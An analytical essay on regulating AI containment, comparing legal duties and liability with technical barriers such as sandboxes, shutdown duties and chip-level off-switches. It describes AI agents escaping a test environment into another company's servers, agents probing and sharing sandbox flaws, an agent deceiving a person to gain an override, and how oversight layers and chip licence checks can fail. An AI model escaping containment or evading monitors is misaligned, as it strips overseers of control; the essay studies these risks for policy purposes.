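Britain made containment a legal duty for companies as well as universities. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone who works with genetically modified microbes must assess the risk, assign the work to one of four classes and apply the containment measures the regulations list. Work in the two most dangerous classes requires official consent before it begins. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, can visit the laboratory, and breaking the regulations is a crime.

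Containment barriers can decay even when the law requires them. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company both handled it under a government licence. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from damaged drains and left the site on vehicles. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work, but nobody had agreed who would pay for it. The government department that licensed and inspected the institute also had a conflict of interest, because it was one of the institute's main customers.

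In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, accept unannounced inspections and immediately report any release. Exposing a worker inside the laboratory counts as a release, as does letting a pathogen or toxin past the main barriers. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010. They identified eleven infections among laboratory workers, none of which was fatal or spread to another person.

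That is one infection for every 66 reports. Many of the reports were probably precautionary, but if laboratories had only had to report infections, the regulator would have missed nearly all of these failures. California's SB 53 comes close to such a rule for AI, since most of its reporting duties apply only after somebody is hurt.

### Rylands v Fletcher

Courts can also create a duty to contain something without specifying any barrier, by making its keeper pay for the damage if it escapes. The classic authority is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). The owners of a mill had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir above old mine shafts filled with soil. The water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owners liable, even though the engineer and the contractor had been careless and the owners had not.

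The owners still had to pay. The judges approved a rule stated by Mr Justice Blackburn in a lower court that a person who collects something on their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth added that the keeper is responsible "however careful he may have been". Blackburn allowed exceptions where the escape was the victim's own fault or perhaps an act of God.

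The rule is narrower than these phrases suggest. Lord Cairns applied it only to a "non-natural" use of land. According to an Oxford University Press study guide, a 1913 case, *Rickards v Lothian*, defined this as a special use that brings increased danger, excluding ordinary uses and those "proper for the general benefit of the community". An AI developer would certainly argue that its work benefits the community. The 1913 case also excused a landlord after a malicious stranger caused a flood, so by analogy a developer might escape liability for what thieves did with stolen model weights. In 1994 the House of Lords added that the type of damage must have been foreseeable. The English rule also protects only interests in land, so it would not help most victims of a runaway agent.

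American law has a broader version for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. An activity qualifies if it remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care and if most people do not engage in it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Millions of people use AI, but hardly anyone trains a frontier model, so the second condition seems easier to meet for training than for use.

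Strict liability would make the victim's case much simpler. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and much of the evidence for that is public only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would mainly have to show that the agents came from OpenAI and caused the damage. OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to an unknown flaw in someone else's server software.

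A developer still could not pay for a large enough disaster, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been much worse. Suppose an escape causes $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion. The expected loss from the larger disaster is $100 million, so a court would order the developer to pay $110 million. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money. However, the court would need a credible estimate of the chance of the larger disaster, and the two sides' experts would be unlikely to agree on one.

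### SB 1047's duties before training

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI specifies how strong developers' barriers must be. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep those models secure. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required more than the current state laws.

A summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the bill's main duties for developers. Before training a frontier model, a developer would have had to implement a comprehensive safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers.

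SB 1047 would have required developers to have containment in place before training a model, much as a reactor operator must build the containment before loading the fuel. This timing was probably the best part of the bill. The shutdown duty would have covered training runs as well as finished models, but only copies that the developer controlled. The bill would also have required cloud companies to be able to cut off customers who were using their computers to train frontier models. But it let developers write their own protocols and required no equivalent of a reactor's leak test to show whether the barriers worked.

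In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in risky settings. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

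Newsom's objection about size cannot have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a computing threshold. His demand for evidence was more substantial. In 2024 no agent had broken out of a developer's test environment and into another company's servers, so lawmakers could reasonably doubt that a shutdown duty would ever matter. They have had less reason to doubt it since July 2026, but nobody has revived the bill's shutdown duty in California law. In 2025 the committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, and noted in its analysis that the proposal would not require them to have that ability.

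### The House kill-switch bill

The idea of a mandatory kill switch returned in Congress two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require a kill switch for the most powerful frontier models. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or otherwise limit its model.

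The bill would let the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company without the required switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. These fines are large compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if a shutdown would cost it most of its business, paying the fine might be cheaper.

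Congress has not passed the bill. In November President Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, which may make the bill less likely to pass.

The government would also need to know whom to send an order to. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had begun stopping its tests before anyone traced the attack to its agents, so an order would have come too late. The power would be more useful if a company refused to stop a model, or if a model kept causing harm for weeks.

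The federal government can already cut off access to a model in some circumstances. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The controls worked quickly but cut off users they did not cover, and blocking customers' access would not have stopped agents running inside the company.

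### Controls built into chips

A shutdown order works only if the company is willing to obey it or afraid not to. Some researchers therefore propose building the off switch into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed controls by how close they are to working. Several, such as inspections and export controls, are not really built into chips, and these are generally the ones that already exist.

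| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records, coarse monitoring of power use, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Requires research and development | Meters on the chip that count computing operations, off-switches, proof of how a developer trained a model |
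| Speculative | Chips that limit their own connections to other chips, training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

The most detailed off-switch design that Ansari describes would spread thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit holds a computing allowance that runs down with use. The chip's operator needs a new cryptographically signed licence to top it up. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit disables part of the chip. With 10,000 circuits of about 40,000 transistors each, the design would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A milder version would let an unlicensed chip run at 1% of its normal speed.

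Location checks are much closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Setting up and running such a system might cost under $1 million over several years.

Off-switches can't be introduced as quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had started when the paper came out in April 2026, the controls would become common between late 2031 and 2034, and chips sold in the meantime would have no off-switch.

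The owner of a chip can also attack it physically. Ansari expects existing techniques to stop most companies that want to avoid a rule. Well-funded criminals could try to corrupt the licence check by disturbing the chip's voltage, and a state with a specialised laboratory could edit an individual chip's circuits. Editing thousands of chips would be impractical even for a state, though it might plant a flaw in the design or at the factory. Ansari therefore argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

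Licensed chips could help with containment by limiting where a stolen or escaped model can run. They would do little about an agent running where it is supposed to. OpenAI was entitled to use the chips its agents ran on, so a licence check would have let them run. Licensed chips also would not stop a small model from running on ordinary hardware. Researchers have so far trained models of up to ten billion parameters across many sites over normal internet connections, which weakens controls that rely on large clusters of chips.

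The licences also raise a political objection, because whoever can withhold them can switch off other countries' computing. For now, that would mostly be the United States. Some proposals would require several governments to agree, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design. Chip controls also depend on a handful of companies making all the advanced chips, which may no longer be true by the time the switches are ready.

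### How well the comparison holds up

A leak test of a reactor building remains informative until the building ages or somebody alters it, because radioactive steam presses equally on every part of the wall. An AI agent, however, may look for a weak spot, try again after a failure and tell other agents what it has found, as hundreds did on OpenAI's server. A sandbox test is therefore good evidence only about agents no better at finding flaws than the ones that took part.

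Nuclear law deals with intelligent attackers to some extent. Applicants for certain newer reactors have to analyse what would happen if an experienced or inexperienced pilot flew a large airliner into the plant, and show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact. AI differs because the possible attacker is already inside the barrier and its abilities have no known upper limit, whereas an airliner's weight and speed are limited.

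Giving test agents unfair advantages, such as the sandbox's source code, is a reasonable equivalent of testing a building at full accident pressure. But it can't show how well the sandbox would contain a model that does not exist yet.

Copying is another difference, though only a partial one, since microbes copy themselves too. That is why a leaking drain at Pirbright led to outbreaks on nearby farms. But a virus needs hosts, and vets can trace and slaughter infected animals. Radioactive material cannot multiply, and iodine-131 decays by half every eight days, so less than a thousandth is left after 80. Copied model weights do not decay, and someone on the other side of the world can have a working copy within hours. A containment law for AI has to prevent the first copy, because cleaning up afterwards may be impossible.

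Licensing power reactors works partly because inspectors can find every one. Large training centres are also fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity, so a government could license them in much the same way. It could not license every computer capable of running a finished model.

The most serious legal difficulty is that nobody agrees on how much containment is enough for AI. An engineer can measure how much a reactor building leaks, and a biologist can look up the biosafety level for tuberculosis. RAND's five security levels are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they address theft of model weights, and specialists disagree about the highest levels. A statute that required only "adequate" containment would set an open standard that nobody yet knows how to apply.

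Supporters of a containment law can reply that biologists started without a measure too. The Asilomar participants admitted that their estimates of risk would be largely intuitive at first. NIH issued guidelines on that basis, then began relaxing them within three years as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The American reactor criteria still contain a statement that their development "is not yet complete", more than half a century after they took effect. The unfinished parts include how to design against the simultaneous failure of several backups. Applicants have to deal with such gaps themselves, and the regulator has still licensed plants.

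The history of biology is a good argument against waiting for a perfect standard, but containment rules for AI would be harder to maintain. Biologists paused their work first, set strict rules and loosened them later. A weakened laboratory bacterium from 1976 is no more dangerous today, so a containment level that was right then is still right. AI developers have not paused, and a barrier that contains this year's model may not contain next year's. Regulators would have to tighten the rules repeatedly, against the wishes of companies that had already paid to meet the old ones.

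A first law could avoid part of the problem by adopting the nuclear requirements that don't depend on knowing how strong a barrier is. It could require a developer to list every connection out of its test environment, show that no single failure would open two barriers, report a broken barrier within hours even if nobody was hurt, and host an inspector on site.

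## Comparing the two approaches

Even if a law requires containment, a government still has to decide how much to rely on the barrier and how much on the people who run it. That decision depends on how the two approaches compare in their pure forms, though most real schemes mix them.

| | Standard of conduct | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what it constrains | People and organisations | The AI system |
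| When it acts | Beforehand, if people fear the penalty, and afterwards, when they pay it | At the moment the system tries to do something |
| What counts as proof | Records, inspections and audits of what people did | Tests of the barrier and mathematical proofs about its software |
| Cost | Cheap to write, costly to enforce | Costly to build and staff, and it makes the system less useful |
| Speed of updating | Usually months or years | Minutes for a software setting, years for a chip |
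| What failure looks like | Someone breaks the rule, which still binds everyone else | The system reaches whatever the barrier was protecting |
| Whether failure can be undone | A court can order compensation | Staff can repair the barrier but cannot recall copied weights |

Engineers can test a barrier before anyone is at risk, by attacking a sandbox before they put an agent in it. Evidence of good conduct comes mostly from records of what people have already done. But the test results go out of date as models improve, while a signed record that two people approved an operation will still be good evidence years later.

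The two approaches also burden companies differently. A company that ignores a conduct rule spends less than one that follows it, at least until it is caught. A barrier takes money and staff, and it prevents some useful work, such as the repairs that the restricted billing agent could not make. Every developer therefore has a reason to choose a weaker barrier than its competitors use, which is an argument for a compulsory minimum.

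Chesterman points out that legislatures can be slow to deliberate and their laws hard to undo. An appeal can last so long that the technology in dispute is obsolete before the court rules. Agencies react faster but have less democratic legitimacy. An engineer can tighten a firewall in minutes, but can also loosen it just as quickly. Hardware barriers can be slower to change than the law. California's SB 53 took effect about 15 months after the governor vetoed its predecessor, while off-switches built into chips would take at least five and a half years to become common.

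Neither approach can reliably undo harm. A court can order compensation for a stolen database, but it cannot erase what the thief learned from it. Rules backed by liability may be enough when money can repair the harm and the developer can afford to pay. The case for requiring technical containment is much stronger if the harm would be permanent or exceed the developer's assets, because then only prevention helps.

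### Models that anyone can download

A developer's containment measures cover only its own computers. If it publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a sandbox, monitoring or an off-switch. They can also retrain the model to be more willing to help with attacks. They could build a new sandbox, but containment would then depend on the goodwill of the people most able to misuse the model.

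Deleting the original file would not help, since the developer cannot reach the copies. The decision to publish therefore covers every later use of the model, including uses nobody has thought of yet. A person or company makes that decision, so a standard of conduct can govern it. For example, a law could forbid publication until a model had passed certain tests, though SB 53 does not go that far.

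Rules also apply to users after a model is published. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime whichever model the intruder used. But the police would have to find one user among perhaps millions, while a regulator of frontier developers has only a handful of companies to watch.

Keeping weights secret also has drawbacks. A ban on publishing weights might have left Hugging Face without the Chinese model it used to analyse the attack on its servers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend only on training models well or restricting access to them.

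### Rules stop at the border

A national ban on publishing model weights would bind only developers against whom the country could enforce it. A jurisdiction with a large market can bind more companies by making compliance with its rules a condition of doing business there, as the EU does with American AI companies. But this gives it little influence over a foreign company that only uses a model internally, or one that publishes weights and does no business in the EU.

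International law fills little of this gap because it mainly binds states. According to Chesterman, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other countries, and must warn those likely to be affected. If it has taken that care, it is not responsible for accidents or for what rogue private groups do. A 1972 treaty offers a stricter model. It makes a state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground from space objects launched from its territory.

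Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its main "red line" would prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control and, more broadly, AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. States would also have to ensure that every deployed AI system has an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would share information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. It would not keep a register of every system, which Chesterman considers unworkable at scale. The same objection applies to the register that Blycha and colleagues propose, unless software can run it almost entirely.

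Under the bargain behind the IAEA, countries without nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology and accept checks that they are not diverting material to make bombs. An AI agency could offer a similar exchange. But Chesterman admits that the United States and China are especially wary of outside constraint, and that stricter international laws attract fewer countries.

Even a successful agency might be small. When Chesterman wrote in 2021, the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million, which made it less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department. That budget is small by the standards of frontier AI. But the IAEA has no enforcement powers of its own and relies in extreme cases on the UN Security Council, so an inspectorate like it, which can only report violations, needs governments willing to act.

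The nuclear comparison also has a technical weakness. Inspectors can find a theft of uranium by checking the stock, because some of it will be missing. Model weights can be copied without changing the original. An AI agency could probably monitor large training centres, but it could not confirm by a similar check that nobody had taken a copy.

States may also be slow to admit an accident. The Soviet government did not promptly report the Chernobyl accident, and a treaty requiring governments to give notice of such accidents followed later that year. Chesterman expects states to accept a similar duty for AI soon after the first true AI emergency, if not before.

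Both of these limits apply if a developer in a country with weak rules publishes the weights of a dangerous model. The developer's barriers no longer matter, and regulators elsewhere could not have stopped the release.

### When safeguards fail together

A company can use standards of conduct and containment to back each other up. The second layer adds less safety if the two tend to fail together.

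Suppose a barrier fails once in 100 years of operation. Oversight, meaning the staff and monitoring tools that should notice a breach and stop the system, misses one failure in ten. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the layers are independent, they fail together once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that a fifth of barrier failures also disable the oversight, perhaps because both depend on the same server. The rate of joint failure is

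*b* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

where *b* is the yearly rate of barrier failures, *c* the share of them that also disable oversight, and *m* the share that working oversight misses. With these numbers it is 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 2.8 failures in 1,000 years. That is nearly three times the independent rate, although neither layer has become worse at its own job.

The table shows what happens if the company improves its oversight so that it misses only one failure in a hundred.

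| Share of barrier failures that also disable oversight | Joint failures in 1,000 years if oversight misses 1 in 10 | If it misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

If the layers fail independently, cutting oversight failures tenfold also cuts joint failures tenfold. At a shared-failure rate of 20%, the same improvement removes only about a quarter of the joint failures. The company would do slightly better to halve the shared failures instead, for example by moving the monitoring to separate machines. Across an industry with 50 such barriers, joint failures would happen about once every 20 years if the layers were independent, and once every seven years at a joint-failure rate of 2.8 in 1,000.

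Common-cause failure is likely when one company designs a barrier, tests it and reports on it. If the designers forget a channel, the same people will probably leave it out of the tests, the monitoring and the report to the regulator. The layers may share equipment, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach. They may also share an AI model. Anthropic had Claude search for signs that Claude models had reached the internet, and a reviewing model from the same family may overlook the same things.

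The layers also share incentives. Pressure to finish a project can lead the designer to take a shortcut, the tester to accept it and the manager to describe it generously. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), an opinion column, notes that a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say the companies do not take safety seriously enough and cannot be trusted. People who leave a company unhappy may not be typical, but even an honest team under pressure can make the same mistake at every stage.

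An outside monitor can therefore be valuable even if they miss many failures. In the example, perfect internal oversight would still leave two joint failures in 1,000 years, because a fifth of barrier failures disable it. If an outside monitor caught just half of the failures that the company's existing oversight misses, the rate would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 years. The monitor would have to act in time and have a separate source of information, since a monitor who sees only what the company provides would miss the same things the company does. Outsiders also know less about the system, so the company still needs its own testers.

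Nobody knows what share of failures at frontier developers are common-cause failures. A regulator could start to estimate it if companies had to report every broken barrier and whether their monitoring was still working at the time.

### Room to disobey

A perfectly effective barrier can still be objectionable if it constrains people. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) argues that law treats people as agents who can understand a rule, think about it and control what they do. Commanding anything that lacks these abilities is pointless, like ordering trees to drop their leaves on 14 October. Under a speed limit, "non-compliance is always an option", but a car that cannot exceed the limit removes that option.

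Being able to break a rule has practical uses. Someone driving an injured child to hospital can break the speed limit, explain why afterwards and hope that a court accepts the excuse. People can also dispute what a rule means, or break it openly to show that it is unjust. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) describes how legal texts leave room for conflicting interpretations, whereas control by computer code bypasses interpretation. One of its examples is a golf cart whose GPS keeps it on a fixed path. A golfer cannot drive the cart off that path, even with a good reason.

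Lucy thinks people could in principle measure the loss. A formula from the philosopher Hillel Steiner expresses a person's overall freedom as

free actions ÷ (free actions + blocked actions)

Lucy adapts an example from the philosopher Ian Carter in which two people could each walk down a street, take and drink a neighbour's orange juice, and walk away. If a geofence keeps one of them off the neighbour's premises, that person's score falls from 3/3 to 2/3. The lost third is the option to commit a petty theft, and its loss is hard to regret. Lucy recognises this difficulty. Regretting the loss makes sense only if people's ability to choose has value even when they choose badly, and the article contains relatively little defence of that view.

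The argument is much weaker when the thing constrained is a machine. Lucy accepts that AI systems can be agents in the thin sense that they observe their surroundings and act on what they observe, as even a program that turns on the heating does. But Lucy classes AI systems as tools, which have value only because they are useful to people. Humans, and quite possibly animals, also have value of their own, perhaps because they can set their own ends. On this view, a sandbox takes nothing from an AI agent that matters for the agent's sake. Lucy asserts that AI systems are tools more than proves it, and anyone who thinks a future AI system could set its own ends in the relevant sense would disagree.

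A practical version of the objection remains, because disobedience can correct other people's mistakes. O'Keefe and co-authors want AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders. A contained agent can still do this, since refusing does not require a network connection, but it could not report its employer to the police. That loss seems acceptable while agents still misjudge what they are allowed to do, provided that human employees can make the report.

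Controls on machines can also constrain people with good reasons to use those machines, such as Hugging Face's analysts and the customers Anthropic cut off in June. The legitimacy of a technical control therefore depends on whom it affects in practice. A sandbox around an internal test raises far fewer of Lucy's concerns than a chip that a foreign government can switch off.

One remedy is to let people challenge the control. Ződi and Bódig credit the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt with the idea of building contestation into the technology. For AI, this might mean an appeal to a person who can lift a restriction within the hour. But every override is another way out of containment, and an agent might use it by deceiving the person in charge. It would be safer to let people appeal against limits on their own use of AI than to let them open a sandbox on request.

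A legislature can also decide which barriers are compulsory and who may challenge them. The public has more reason to accept barriers set this way than those a company chooses privately. Ződi and Bódig expect the balance between law and code to change in this way, and doubt that code will simply replace law.

### Suleyman's case for containment first

Suleyman, whose broad definition of containment includes laws, argues that governments "regulate the last wave" because they can prepare only for what they anticipate. Rules also leave in place the financial and strategic rewards for developing the technology, and they do not stop accidents or determined criminals. He still wants rules, and Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) describes his campaign for governments to license powerful AI systems.

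Suleyman has since used "containment" in a sense closer to the narrow one. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he separates containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. In a post on X quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely."

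That order ranks containment above training, not above law. It is sensible, because a barrier that works only if the system cooperates is not much of a barrier. But Suleyman also writes that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to keep superintelligent systems contained "in perpetuity", and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how. Engineers can build the barriers, but getting every company in the world to maintain them forever is a job for rules. His own plan is to build systems for particular fields, such as medicine, which he expects to be easier to contain. (He leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, so he also has a product to defend.)

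Suleyman's 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, proposes ten steps towards containment in the broad sense, including safety research, audits, treaties and a popular movement. In *AI's Wave*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs doubt that such containment is achievable and find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the steps. Suleyman calls for an Apollo programme for AI safety, but the reviewers think an international effort would be more like ending poverty than landing on the moon. They also question whether any country or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI.

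In a review of *The Coming Wave* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, US Air Force captain Brad Worley calls most of the steps "largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, and accuses Suleyman of overstating the threat. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* calls the steps "generally sensible". Both judgements could be right, since a sensible policy can be politically unachievable.

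These doubts are mostly about politics. They are a good reason to question whether every developer will build a strong sandbox, but not to give up on sandboxes, because one company can disconnect a test network without a treaty or a popular movement.

A more drastic option is not to build the most dangerous systems at all. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. This would count as elimination, which safety engineers rank above any barrier. If the ban worked, nobody would need to know whether a sandbox could contain a superintelligence. However, a ban is itself a standard of conduct. It would need a definition that developers could apply before they built a prohibited system, and a way to detect violations in countries that had not agreed to it.

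### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on the society around AI systems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. (In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet.) They argue that many AI executives assume superintelligence will overcome these obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same and so concentrate on slowing AI down. Others, at the opposite extreme, treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit them.

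They hold that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The need for reform affects both standards of conduct and containment. California's emergency services office, for example, has no power under SB 53 to inspect developers. While the office remains that weak, a better law or a better sandbox would achieve less than it could.

Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad range of defences, with resilience at the centre because it is now the most neglected. Resilience is the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. For instance, a hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attack came from an escaped agent, a criminal with downloaded weights or a foreign government. The backups would still help if a foreign developer published a dangerous model, even though the developer's barriers and other countries' rules would not.

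Suppose each joint failure in the layering example causes $1 billion of damage. At 2.8 failures in 1,000 years, the expected loss is $2.8 million a year. Preparation that halves the damage lowers this to $1.4 million a year, which saves as much as the outside monitor did. But the preparation also reduces the damage from every other source, whereas the monitor reduces the risk from one company.

The hospital pays for its backups even though somebody else created the risk, so without a subsidy or a levy on developers, many possible victims will spend too little on protection. Kapoor and colleagues' main argument also creates a difficulty for their remedy, because if organisations change slowly, they will be slow to become resilient, and attackers can use a new model before hospitals have budgeted for defences against it.

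Some researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This is some reason to expect more time to prepare, at least for changes that depend on open-ended work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an intruder can easily check whether an attack has worked.

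Resilience is also of limited use against irreversible harm. If someone used an AI model to help create a pandemic, spare hospital beds and fast vaccine production would save many lives, but people would still die before the vaccine was ready.
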